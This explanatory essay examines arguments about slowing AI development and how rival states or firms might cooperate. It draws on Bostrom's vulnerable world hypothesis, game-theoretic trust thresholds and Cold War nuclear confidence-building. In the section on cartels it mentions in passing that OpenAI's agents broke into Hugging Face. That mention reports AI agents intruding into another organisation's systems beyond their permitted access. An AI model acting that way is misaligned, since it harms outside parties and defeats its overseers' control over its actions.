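Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. He called it a form of murder to prevent AI that would have saved people. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen calculated that if the American economy had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. Slowing progress slightly can therefore leave later generations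 much poorer.

People who want to slow AI down also worry about delaying its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

A simple sum shows when delay is worth its cost. Count only people alive today, and let N be their number. Let D be the number of deaths that the technology would prevent each year once it existed. A delay of t years then costs tD lives. If the delay reduces the chance of extinction by Δp, it saves an expected NΔp lives. The two are equal when

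Δp = tD/N

About 62 million people die each year, out of 8.3 billion. If the technology would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay has to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.37 percentage points (31 million divided by 8.3 billion) to prevent as many expected deaths as it allows. This threshold depends heavily on whose interests count and how they are measured.

| Whose interests count | What the technology would do | Reduction in risk needed for each year of delay |
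|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive, counting lives | Prevent half of all deaths | 0.37 points |
| Everyone alive, counting years of life | Prevent half of all deaths, adding 15 years to each life saved (extinction would cost 40 years each) | 0.14 points |
| Everyone alive, counting lives | Prevent all deaths, including those from old age | 0.75 points |
| One 80-year-old | Stop ageing | About 5 points |
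| All future generations | Let humanity spread through space | Less than a millionth of a point |

The last row comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. That result depends on giving people who might never be born the same weight as people alive now. The row above it matters politically because many powerful people are old.

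The same sum can include lost income. If the technology would raise growth by five percentage points a year, a year's delay would leave people about 5% poorer in every later year than they would be without the delay. For someone who earns $60,000, that is $3,000 a year, or $120,000 over 40 years. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, a figure based largely on the extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs. At that rate, $120,000 is worth a 0.9% risk of death. Adding this to the figure in the first row would more than triple it, to about 1.3 points.

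Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety research. If the risk of extinction is 10% and two years of research would halve it, delay gains five percentage points, which is more than the 2.6 points it loses even when lost income is included. If the risk is only 0.2%, halving it gains 0.1 points, and delay isn't worth it on any of the measures that count only people alive today.

Andreessen's conclusion therefore follows if the danger is tiny, or if delay would do little to reduce it. He does think the danger is tiny. Cowen has argued instead that nobody can foresee where AI will lead and that we should go ahead anyway. But someone who has no idea how dangerous a technology is can't be confident that the risk is below 1%.

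The calculation leaves out several things. People could keep using today's AI to look for cures while developers held back more powerful systems, which would reduce the harm from delay. Delay would do more harm if the new technology could protect people from other dangers, such as a natural pandemic. Racing doesn't always bring the benefits sooner, because a serious accident can set a technology back by decades. After Chernobyl, Italy closed all its nuclear power plants.

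The argument still has force against long or vague delays. Anyone who proposes one ought to say what researchers would do with the time and when the delay would end. The argument has much less force against cooperation that slows nothing down, such as sharing a method for preventing accidents.

### Who would write the rules?

Cory Doctorow, a writer and critic of big technology companies, suspects AI companies of warning about the dangers of AI because they want to stop competing. Customers can switch chatbots almost for free, so each company has to keep spending money on better models to keep its customers. The companies would all make more money if they agreed to stop, but antitrust law forbids such an agreement, and customers could switch to free Chinese models. Doctorow argues that a government frightened of superintelligence could solve both problems for the companies by approving the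 agreement and banning the Chinese models.

Doctorow gives three examples to show that technology companies like to collude. In the first, several companies secretly promised not to recruit each other's engineers, which led to legal settlements. In the second, Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year, which Doctorow regards as a bribe to stay out of search. An American judge ruled in 2024 that Google had used such deals to maintain an illegal monopoly. The third, an advertising deal between Google and Facebook, is weaker evidence because a judge threw out the claim that it was an illegal conspiracy.

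The companies have asked for something like what Doctorow fears. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that American companies can coordinate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", although they also propose a way to structure talks about AI safety.

Doctorow thinks the danger is mostly hype. That is hard to maintain after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but his suspicion that the danger would serve as an excuse for a cartel doesn't depend on it being hype, because a real danger would be an even better excuse.

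A cartel can also do some good. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1974 that the monopolist is the conservationist's friend, because a monopolist raises prices by producing less. If a product endangers people who don't buy it, producing less of it may protect them. But companies would choose the most profitable restrictions. They might agree to keep prices high and newcomers out, while each continued its most dangerous research in private. A safety agreement deserves more trust if it limits a specific danger, leaves prices alone and lets any company that meets its standard compete.

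A company that holds back on its own isn't forming a cartel, but it isn't always making a sacrifice either. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of its delay. This suggests that investors weren't very worried about the delay, but it doesn't show that the delay was a commercial trick, since share prices move for many reasons.

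A second worry is that companies will end up policing themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but notes that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei compares the outside evaluators in his plan to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks accept those supervisors only because governments force them to.

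Evaluators' pay is another problem. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If it paid evaluators that much, they would depend on the company they were judging. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's employees, many would eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts.

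Amodei's answer is to ask for laws. His September essay called on governments to require evaluators at other leading companies, and his November essay proposes legislation that would also include risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. A law would deal with Karpf's point about force but not entirely with his point about influence, because the companies know more about AI than legislators do and can steer them towards rules that suit the market leaders. A regulator could reduce the problem by paying evaluators from a levy on the whole industry and barring them for some years from working for a company they had inspected.

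None of these arguments is a reason to prefer a race without rules. Karpf himself thinks a handful of unregulated companies racing for customers is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

### Would control require a world government?

In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that it had required only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In that case, Szilard couldn't have kept the discovery secret for long, since other physicists would have made it too. Soon any competent student could have destroyed a city, and some students would have done it.

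Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

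The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even very serious crimes. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim it is true.

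He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people choose it | A nuclear bomb made from household materials | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the attacker could survive | A body that can make states cooperate |
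| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little harm | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | Rules that every state enforces |
| 0 | A technology carries a danger that nobody has recognised | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | More careful research, if others also wait |

Rivalry between states is the main problem in type 2a, and a type 0 disaster could happen even if all states cooperated perfectly. Some cases lie in between. In 1954, American scientists tested a bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Bostrom asks what would have happened if their predecessors in 1945 had found a 1% chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to rule it out. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would.

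According to Bostrom, a general ability to survive "black balls" (technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them) would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears cameras and microphones around the neck. AI monitors the recordings and alerts a human officer to suspicious behavior. If this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of the world's income. He adds that a state that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone else, so a world authority might have to compel it.

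He also argues that waiting for a clear warning may be too risky, because a dangerous recipe could spread within hours, while a surveillance system would take years to build.

The obvious objection is that a tyrant could take over an authority that can see everything and overrule every state. Nobody inside could then organise a revolt, and no free country would remain outside to help. If that tyranny were permanent, it would itself be an existential catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan developed this worry in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). His rough guess was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

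Bostrom acknowledges this danger, warning that a world government would have a "single point of failure". He says the hypothesis is only one consideration in favour of stronger governance.

Whether such an authority would make the world safer depends on risks that nobody knows how to estimate reliably. Suppose that without it, the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.1%. The authority would cut that risk by 90%, but would have a 0.2% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. Over a century, the chance of one disaster or the other is about 10% without the authority and 19% with it. If the original risk were 1% a year instead, the chance would be 63% without the authority and 26% with it.

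Some protections don't require surveillance of everyone. Better vaccines and air filters, for example, would make an engineered germ less deadly. Bostrom himself suggests narrower steps, such as background checks for staff at some biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. He considers these only partial solutions because they would work against only some of the technologies that could cause catastrophe.

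Most of the cooperation that states have tried has not required anything like a world government. International chemical weapons inspectors can visit factories, but they have no army and can't tax or arrest anyone. Even the agency that the United States proposed in 1946 would have had authority only over atomic energy. The dilemma arises with a technology that would let a few people kill billions using ordinary materials. A treaty between governments would not be enough on its own, and anyone who rejects mass surveillance has to hope that such a technology is impossible or that a defence is developed first.

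### Which of these arguments rule out cooperation altogether?

If inspectors could catch all cheating and would never leak a secret, some objections to cooperation would disappear, but others would remain.

| Argument | With perfect inspectors | What it leaves open today |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout is too easy | No longer applies | Hotlines, shared safety research and limits that are easy to check |
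| Build a lead first | Loses most of its force | A deal in which the leader gives up part of its lead |
| Delay costs lives and wealth | Still holds if the danger is small | Safety measures that slow progress very little |
| Companies would form a cartel or police themselves | Still holds if the companies write the rules | Rules that governments write and enforce |
| A world authority could become a tyranny | Becomes stronger | Agreements that give inspectors narrow powers |

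None of the five arguments is a reason to oppose a hotline, and only the argument from delay could be a reason to oppose every kind of limit. Even that argument would persuade only someone who thinks the danger is small or that the extra time would be wasted. A state that simply wants to dominate its rivals would also refuse any limit, but while this should worry its rivals, it doesn't give them a reason to think restraint is a bad idea.

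Measures that guard against breakout can increase the risk of tyranny. Inspectors who could find a hidden laboratory anywhere in the world would make cheating much harder, but they would also have much of the power that people fear in a world government. The right amount of inspection therefore depends on how dangerous a hidden laboratory could be.

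## How can a rival act when it cannot be sure of the other side?

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* opens with this exchange. It describes a stag hunt, because both men would rather stop, but only if the others do. Governments can face the same problem with weapons, and since no inspector catches everything, they have to decide without being sure what the other side is doing.

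### How much confidence is enough?

The payoffs in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* let us work this out. As before, W is what a state gains if it wins safely, or loses if its rival wins safely, |D| is the harm a disaster does to each side, and p is the chance that the winner causes a disaster. Let q be the chance that the rival will hold back.

Compared with holding back, building improves a state's position by (1 − p)W whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, the state can expect to win. If the rival builds, the state turns a certain defeat into an even contest. Building adds to the danger only if the rival holds back, because otherwise the rival's project would create the same danger anyway. The expected cost of that added danger is q × p|D|. Restraint is therefore the better bet when

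q ≥ (1 − p)W/(p|D|)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the formula gives:

| Chance of disaster (p) | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint (q) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 40% | 17% |

When the danger, p, is below 10%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence in the rival is enough to justify holding back. Just above 10%, small changes in p greatly change how much confidence is needed. A government that raises its estimate of the danger from 12% to 20% can hold back with about half as much confidence, so evidence about the technology can partly replace evidence about the rival.

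The rival is making the same calculation. If each side needs to be 63% sure that the other will hold back but is only 60% sure, both will build, even though both would have kept an agreement. The post's author considers this kind of assurance, along with verification, the hard part of any deal.

### What the formula leaves out

The threshold rises if losing would be worse than winning would be good. At a 20% risk, a government that thinks losing would be three times as bad as winning would be good has to be 62% sure of its rival instead of 44%.

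Other omitted factors make restraint easier. For example, two racers may cut more corners than one builder working alone. If a lone builder runs a 15% risk but two racers would run 18%, the confidence a state needs in order to hold back falls from 63% to 54%, because its restraint would also make its rival's project somewhat safer.

The formula's largest omission is time, because it assumes that a state that holds back while its rival builds has lost for good. If either side could start late after discovering that the other had cheated, and still win 30% of the time, the threshold at a 15% risk would drop from 63% to 25%. (If the late starter's chance of winning is w, the new threshold is the original multiplied by 1 − 2w.) Partial restraint works the same way. A state that stops short of the dangerous step but keeps its engineers and factories together has less to fear from misjudging its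 rival. But the rival can see those engineers and factories too, and may doubt that the state intends to keep holding back.

How fast news travels also affects whether a firm should stop first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm suspects its rival of being a fanatic. With the numbers from one of their examples, and a year as the unit of time, stopping first is better for this firm than racing forever if the news takes a month on average to reach the rival and the firm is at least 5% sure that the rival would then stop too. If the news takes a year on average, the firm has to be 11% sure, and if it takes four years, 30%. These thresholds are low because racing in the example carries a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. If the hazard were lower, the firm would need more trust in its rival.

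A state with a big enough lead may not need to trust its rival before it pauses. In a winner-takes-all contest in the model by Roussel and colleagues, each of two equal states would pause alone if it thought a catastrophe was at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. That threshold falls to 4.9 for a leader that would win 70% of the time if both sides followed the same policy, and to 1.4 for one that would win 88% of the time. Pausing in that model means developing carefully, so the result supports using a lead to take precautions more than it supports stopping.

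### Small steps and an invitation

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to build confidence without a treaty, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy, and invites the other to respond in whatever form it likes. Then it carries out the step on schedule. It keeps taking such steps for a considerable time even if the rival doesn't respond, because a suspicious rival will take the first one for a trick. If the rival does respond, the next step can be bigger, and the two sides take turns leading.

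GRIT doesn't require a state to make itself defenceless. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that Osgood's expanded 1980 list of conditions put much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first. She also reports Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in the method ensures that a partner who behaves well over small matters will still do so when it could gain more by cheating.

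A player who follows tit for tat is less patient, cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever the other player did last. The strategy became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, one of the simplest entries, won the first tournament against 13 others and the second against 62. It won because it did fairly well against almost every opponent, although it can never outscore the one it is playing.

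In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1970s code to run again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the replays. A similar but more complicated program by Otto Borufsen, which checks every 25 moves whether its opponent is worth cooperating with, won 31%. The conditions suited tit for tat, since many entrants had read about the first tournament and written programs that would cooperate with it. Among 272 programs, including newer ones trained by machine learning, Borufsen's ranked highest of the original entries, in 16th place.

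Tit for tat does worse when players make mistakes. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, it fell behind Borufsen's program, which came only tenth. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another accident interrupts them. Over a long match, each averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3. A "generous" version that ignores about a third of defections breaks the cycle. Governments misread radar screens and each other's speeches, so some forgiveness makes sense for them too. But forgiveness is riskier for governments, because a program that forgives a defection loses only a few points and has perhaps a hundred rounds left to recover them, while a state cannot recover once its rival has secretly gained a decisive advantage.

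### Signals that only a trustworthy state would send

A hostile state can also make friendly gestures, so the political scientist Andrew Kydd asked which gestures would prove that a state's intentions are friendly. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains his model and tests it in a laboratory.

In this model, two states meet twice, and each time they choose whether to hold back or cheat. A benign state gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if only it cheats, 1 if both cheat, and 0 if only the other cheats. A hostile state instead gets 3 if only it cheats and 2 if both hold back, so it prefers to cheat. Neither state knows the other's type, but each thinks the other is benign with probability t. Payoffs in the first meeting are multiplied by α, so α = 0.5 means half as much is at stake as in the second.

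A hostile state might hold back at first to set a trap. This costs it α, whichever type it faces. In return, with probability t it meets a benign state that now trusts it, and it gets 3 in the second meeting instead of 1. The trap doesn't pay if α is at least 2t. For a benign state, holding back first gains α if the other is benign and loses α if it isn't, and it opens the way to a second-round gain of 2 with another benign state. If t is below one half, that is worth the risk as long as α is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t). A first step therefore separates the two types when

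2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

| Initial trust (t) | Smallest first step that a hostile state would refuse | Largest first step that a benign state would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% of the later stakes | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
| 33% | 67% | 200% |

Some range of step sizes always works, so Kydd concluded that two benign states can reassure each other however suspicious they are at the start. This partly answers Wheeler's objection, because a step too small to prove good intentions can be made larger. At 10% trust, though, the range is so narrow that a government could easily miss it.

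Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play this game for money. As Kydd's model predicts, benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate. When the stakes were lowest, benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals, so a signal was weak evidence that its sender was benign. At the highest stakes they sent nearly 85%, but few players risked sending one. The signals worked less well than they should have. When players began with one-third trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even at moderate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are poor substitutes for national leaders, but they knew the exact odds and payoffs, which no government does, so leaders may find cooperation harder.

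The timing of the sender's loss also matters. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and wants to persuade its rival not to attack first. The state can send four kinds of signal. It can tie its hands, so that it suffers a loss only if it breaks its word, or accept an unrecoverable loss at the outset. It can also commit itself to a series of losses over time, or accept an initial loss that it will partly recover later. Tying hands usually burdens an honest state least, because it never breaks its word and so never suffers the loss. This signal is also the hardest to make believable here, since nobody could penalize a state that dominated all its rivals.

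### Three halts to nuclear testing

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, without a treaty. A year later, President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, but it didn't resume testing. Khrushchev began testing again in the late summer of 1961, and one of the Soviet tests was the largest nuclear explosion ever, at more than fifty megatons, according to a history from the Hoover Institution. The United States was testing underground again within weeks. It had lost little by waiting, but it now had less reason to trust Khrushchev's promises.

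In a speech at American University in June 1963, President Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between them, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

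Waging Nonviolence (2013) attributes the treaty to Kennedy's initiatives, and Bidgood regards it as a success for GRIT. (Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's book that someone in Ann Arbor sent, which doesn't show that he read it.) An article in The New York Review of Books credits the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's desperation to escape the cost of the arms race. The timing partly supports the second account, because Kennedy announced in the same speech that the three governments had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow. His gestures can't have produced the talks, though they may have helped them succeed. Both sides also gave up fairly little under the treaty. Each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, and the United States later exploded more bombs underground than it had tested in all the years before.

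The third halt began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to join. He extended the halt several times, but the Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

Under Kydd's model, the Soviet pause in nuclear testing may have failed to reassure the United States because a hostile government might have offered the same. American officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, so it gave up little by pausing. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons had a similar weakness, because the United States gave up little. But the Reagan administration also wanted to test new weapons, so the two countries may have been in deadlock over testing, and the administration might have refused even if the Soviet Union had given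 up far more.

Gorbachev's patience earned him some trust in the West. In 1986 he let American scientists install seismometers near the main Soviet test site, which showed that he might accept inspection. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that planned to invade the West was unlikely to give up those tanks, and many Western sceptics began to change their minds.

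### The cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and somewhat expanded them for Russia in January 1992. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, estimates that the two sides took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service, the deepest reductions until then. The pledges weren't legally binding, and neither side could verify them.

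This is the best case for unilateral steps, and particular circumstances made them possible. The weapons were meant for a land war in Germany that nobody now expected, so Bush risked little if Gorbachev did nothing. Bush also had reason to hurry. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and a treaty might have taken years while thousands of small warheads remained in republics that were about to become independent. In *Following START*, Fuhrmann and Early argue that these circumstances don't explain the decision without Bush's own willingness to accept risk. They draw on prospect theory, which holds that people gamble more readily when they believe they are facing a loss.

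The informal exchange got the weapons out of the field quickly, but it put no inspectors in place to check how much Russia had kept. Doubts about this grew later, and there was still no way to settle them when relations soured.

### Locks for the other side's weapons

In 1962, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, coded locks meant to prevent unauthorised use. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans. That December, a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear about it. The Soviet Union later developed its own locks, though it is unclear how much the speech influenced that decision.

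In the formula for q, a state that helps its rival avoid an accident lowers the danger to itself, even if the rival never returns the favour. Sharing a warhead lock gives away little, because the lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful or a missile more accurate, so it is an easier step than any cut in weapons.

Sharing weapon locks can cause problems. A general who trusts the locks may agree to send weapons closer to the front or keep more of them ready to fire. Stafford and colleagues found this effect in their model of safer technology. The recipient may also be suspicious. After 2001, the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal but didn't hand over its lock designs, and Pakistani officials worried that American equipment might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. Sharing the principle and letting the other side build its own version, as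 McNaughton did, avoids that worry.

### Steps that help even if the rival cheats

A government that is far below the confidence it needs for full restraint can still do several things.

| Step | If the rival responds | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Protect missiles so that they can survive a first strike | Both can keep fewer on alert | The state has less need to fire on a warning |
| Publish a method for preventing accidents | Both sides become safer | The rival may still use it |
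| Tighten security against theft | Fewer copies of a dangerous technology exist | The state keeps whatever lead it has |
| Improve intelligence on the rival's programme | Both can avoid racing against an imaginary project | The state learns of a real one sooner |
| Stop at a stated point for a fixed time | The halt can become an agreement | The state loses that time and resumes |

Only the last row requires much trust. Embedded evaluators at an AI company belong near the top of such a list because they can catch dangerous mistakes whatever competitors do. Founders Pledge suggests similar work for governments, including research on the safety culture of their bureaucracies and on better assessment of threats. It mainly doubts whether any of this can be made to happen, because agencies and contractors inside each state gain from the competition. Biopreparat's backers, for instance, would not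 have welcomed a better assessment of threats.

A conciliatory step calms a frightened government, but it can persuade a greedy one that nobody will resist. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. According to notes of a meeting in August 1939, he told his generals that his enemies were "little worms" whom he had seen at Munich. Suppose the chance of war is 10%, and a conciliatory step would cut it to 5% if the rival is frightened but raise it to 20% if the rival is greedy. The step makes war less likely only if the chance that the rival is greedy is below one third.

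A state can offer to cooperate while limiting the risk that its rival will exploit the offer. At Munich, Britain and France gave in to a threat and let Germany take territory that made it stronger. Kennedy made his offer eight months after he had forced Khrushchev to remove his missiles from Cuba, and he promised to halt nuclear tests in the atmosphere only as long as other states did the same. When he asked the Senate to approve the test ban treaty, he promised to keep the United States ready to resume atmospheric testing if the Soviet Union cheated.
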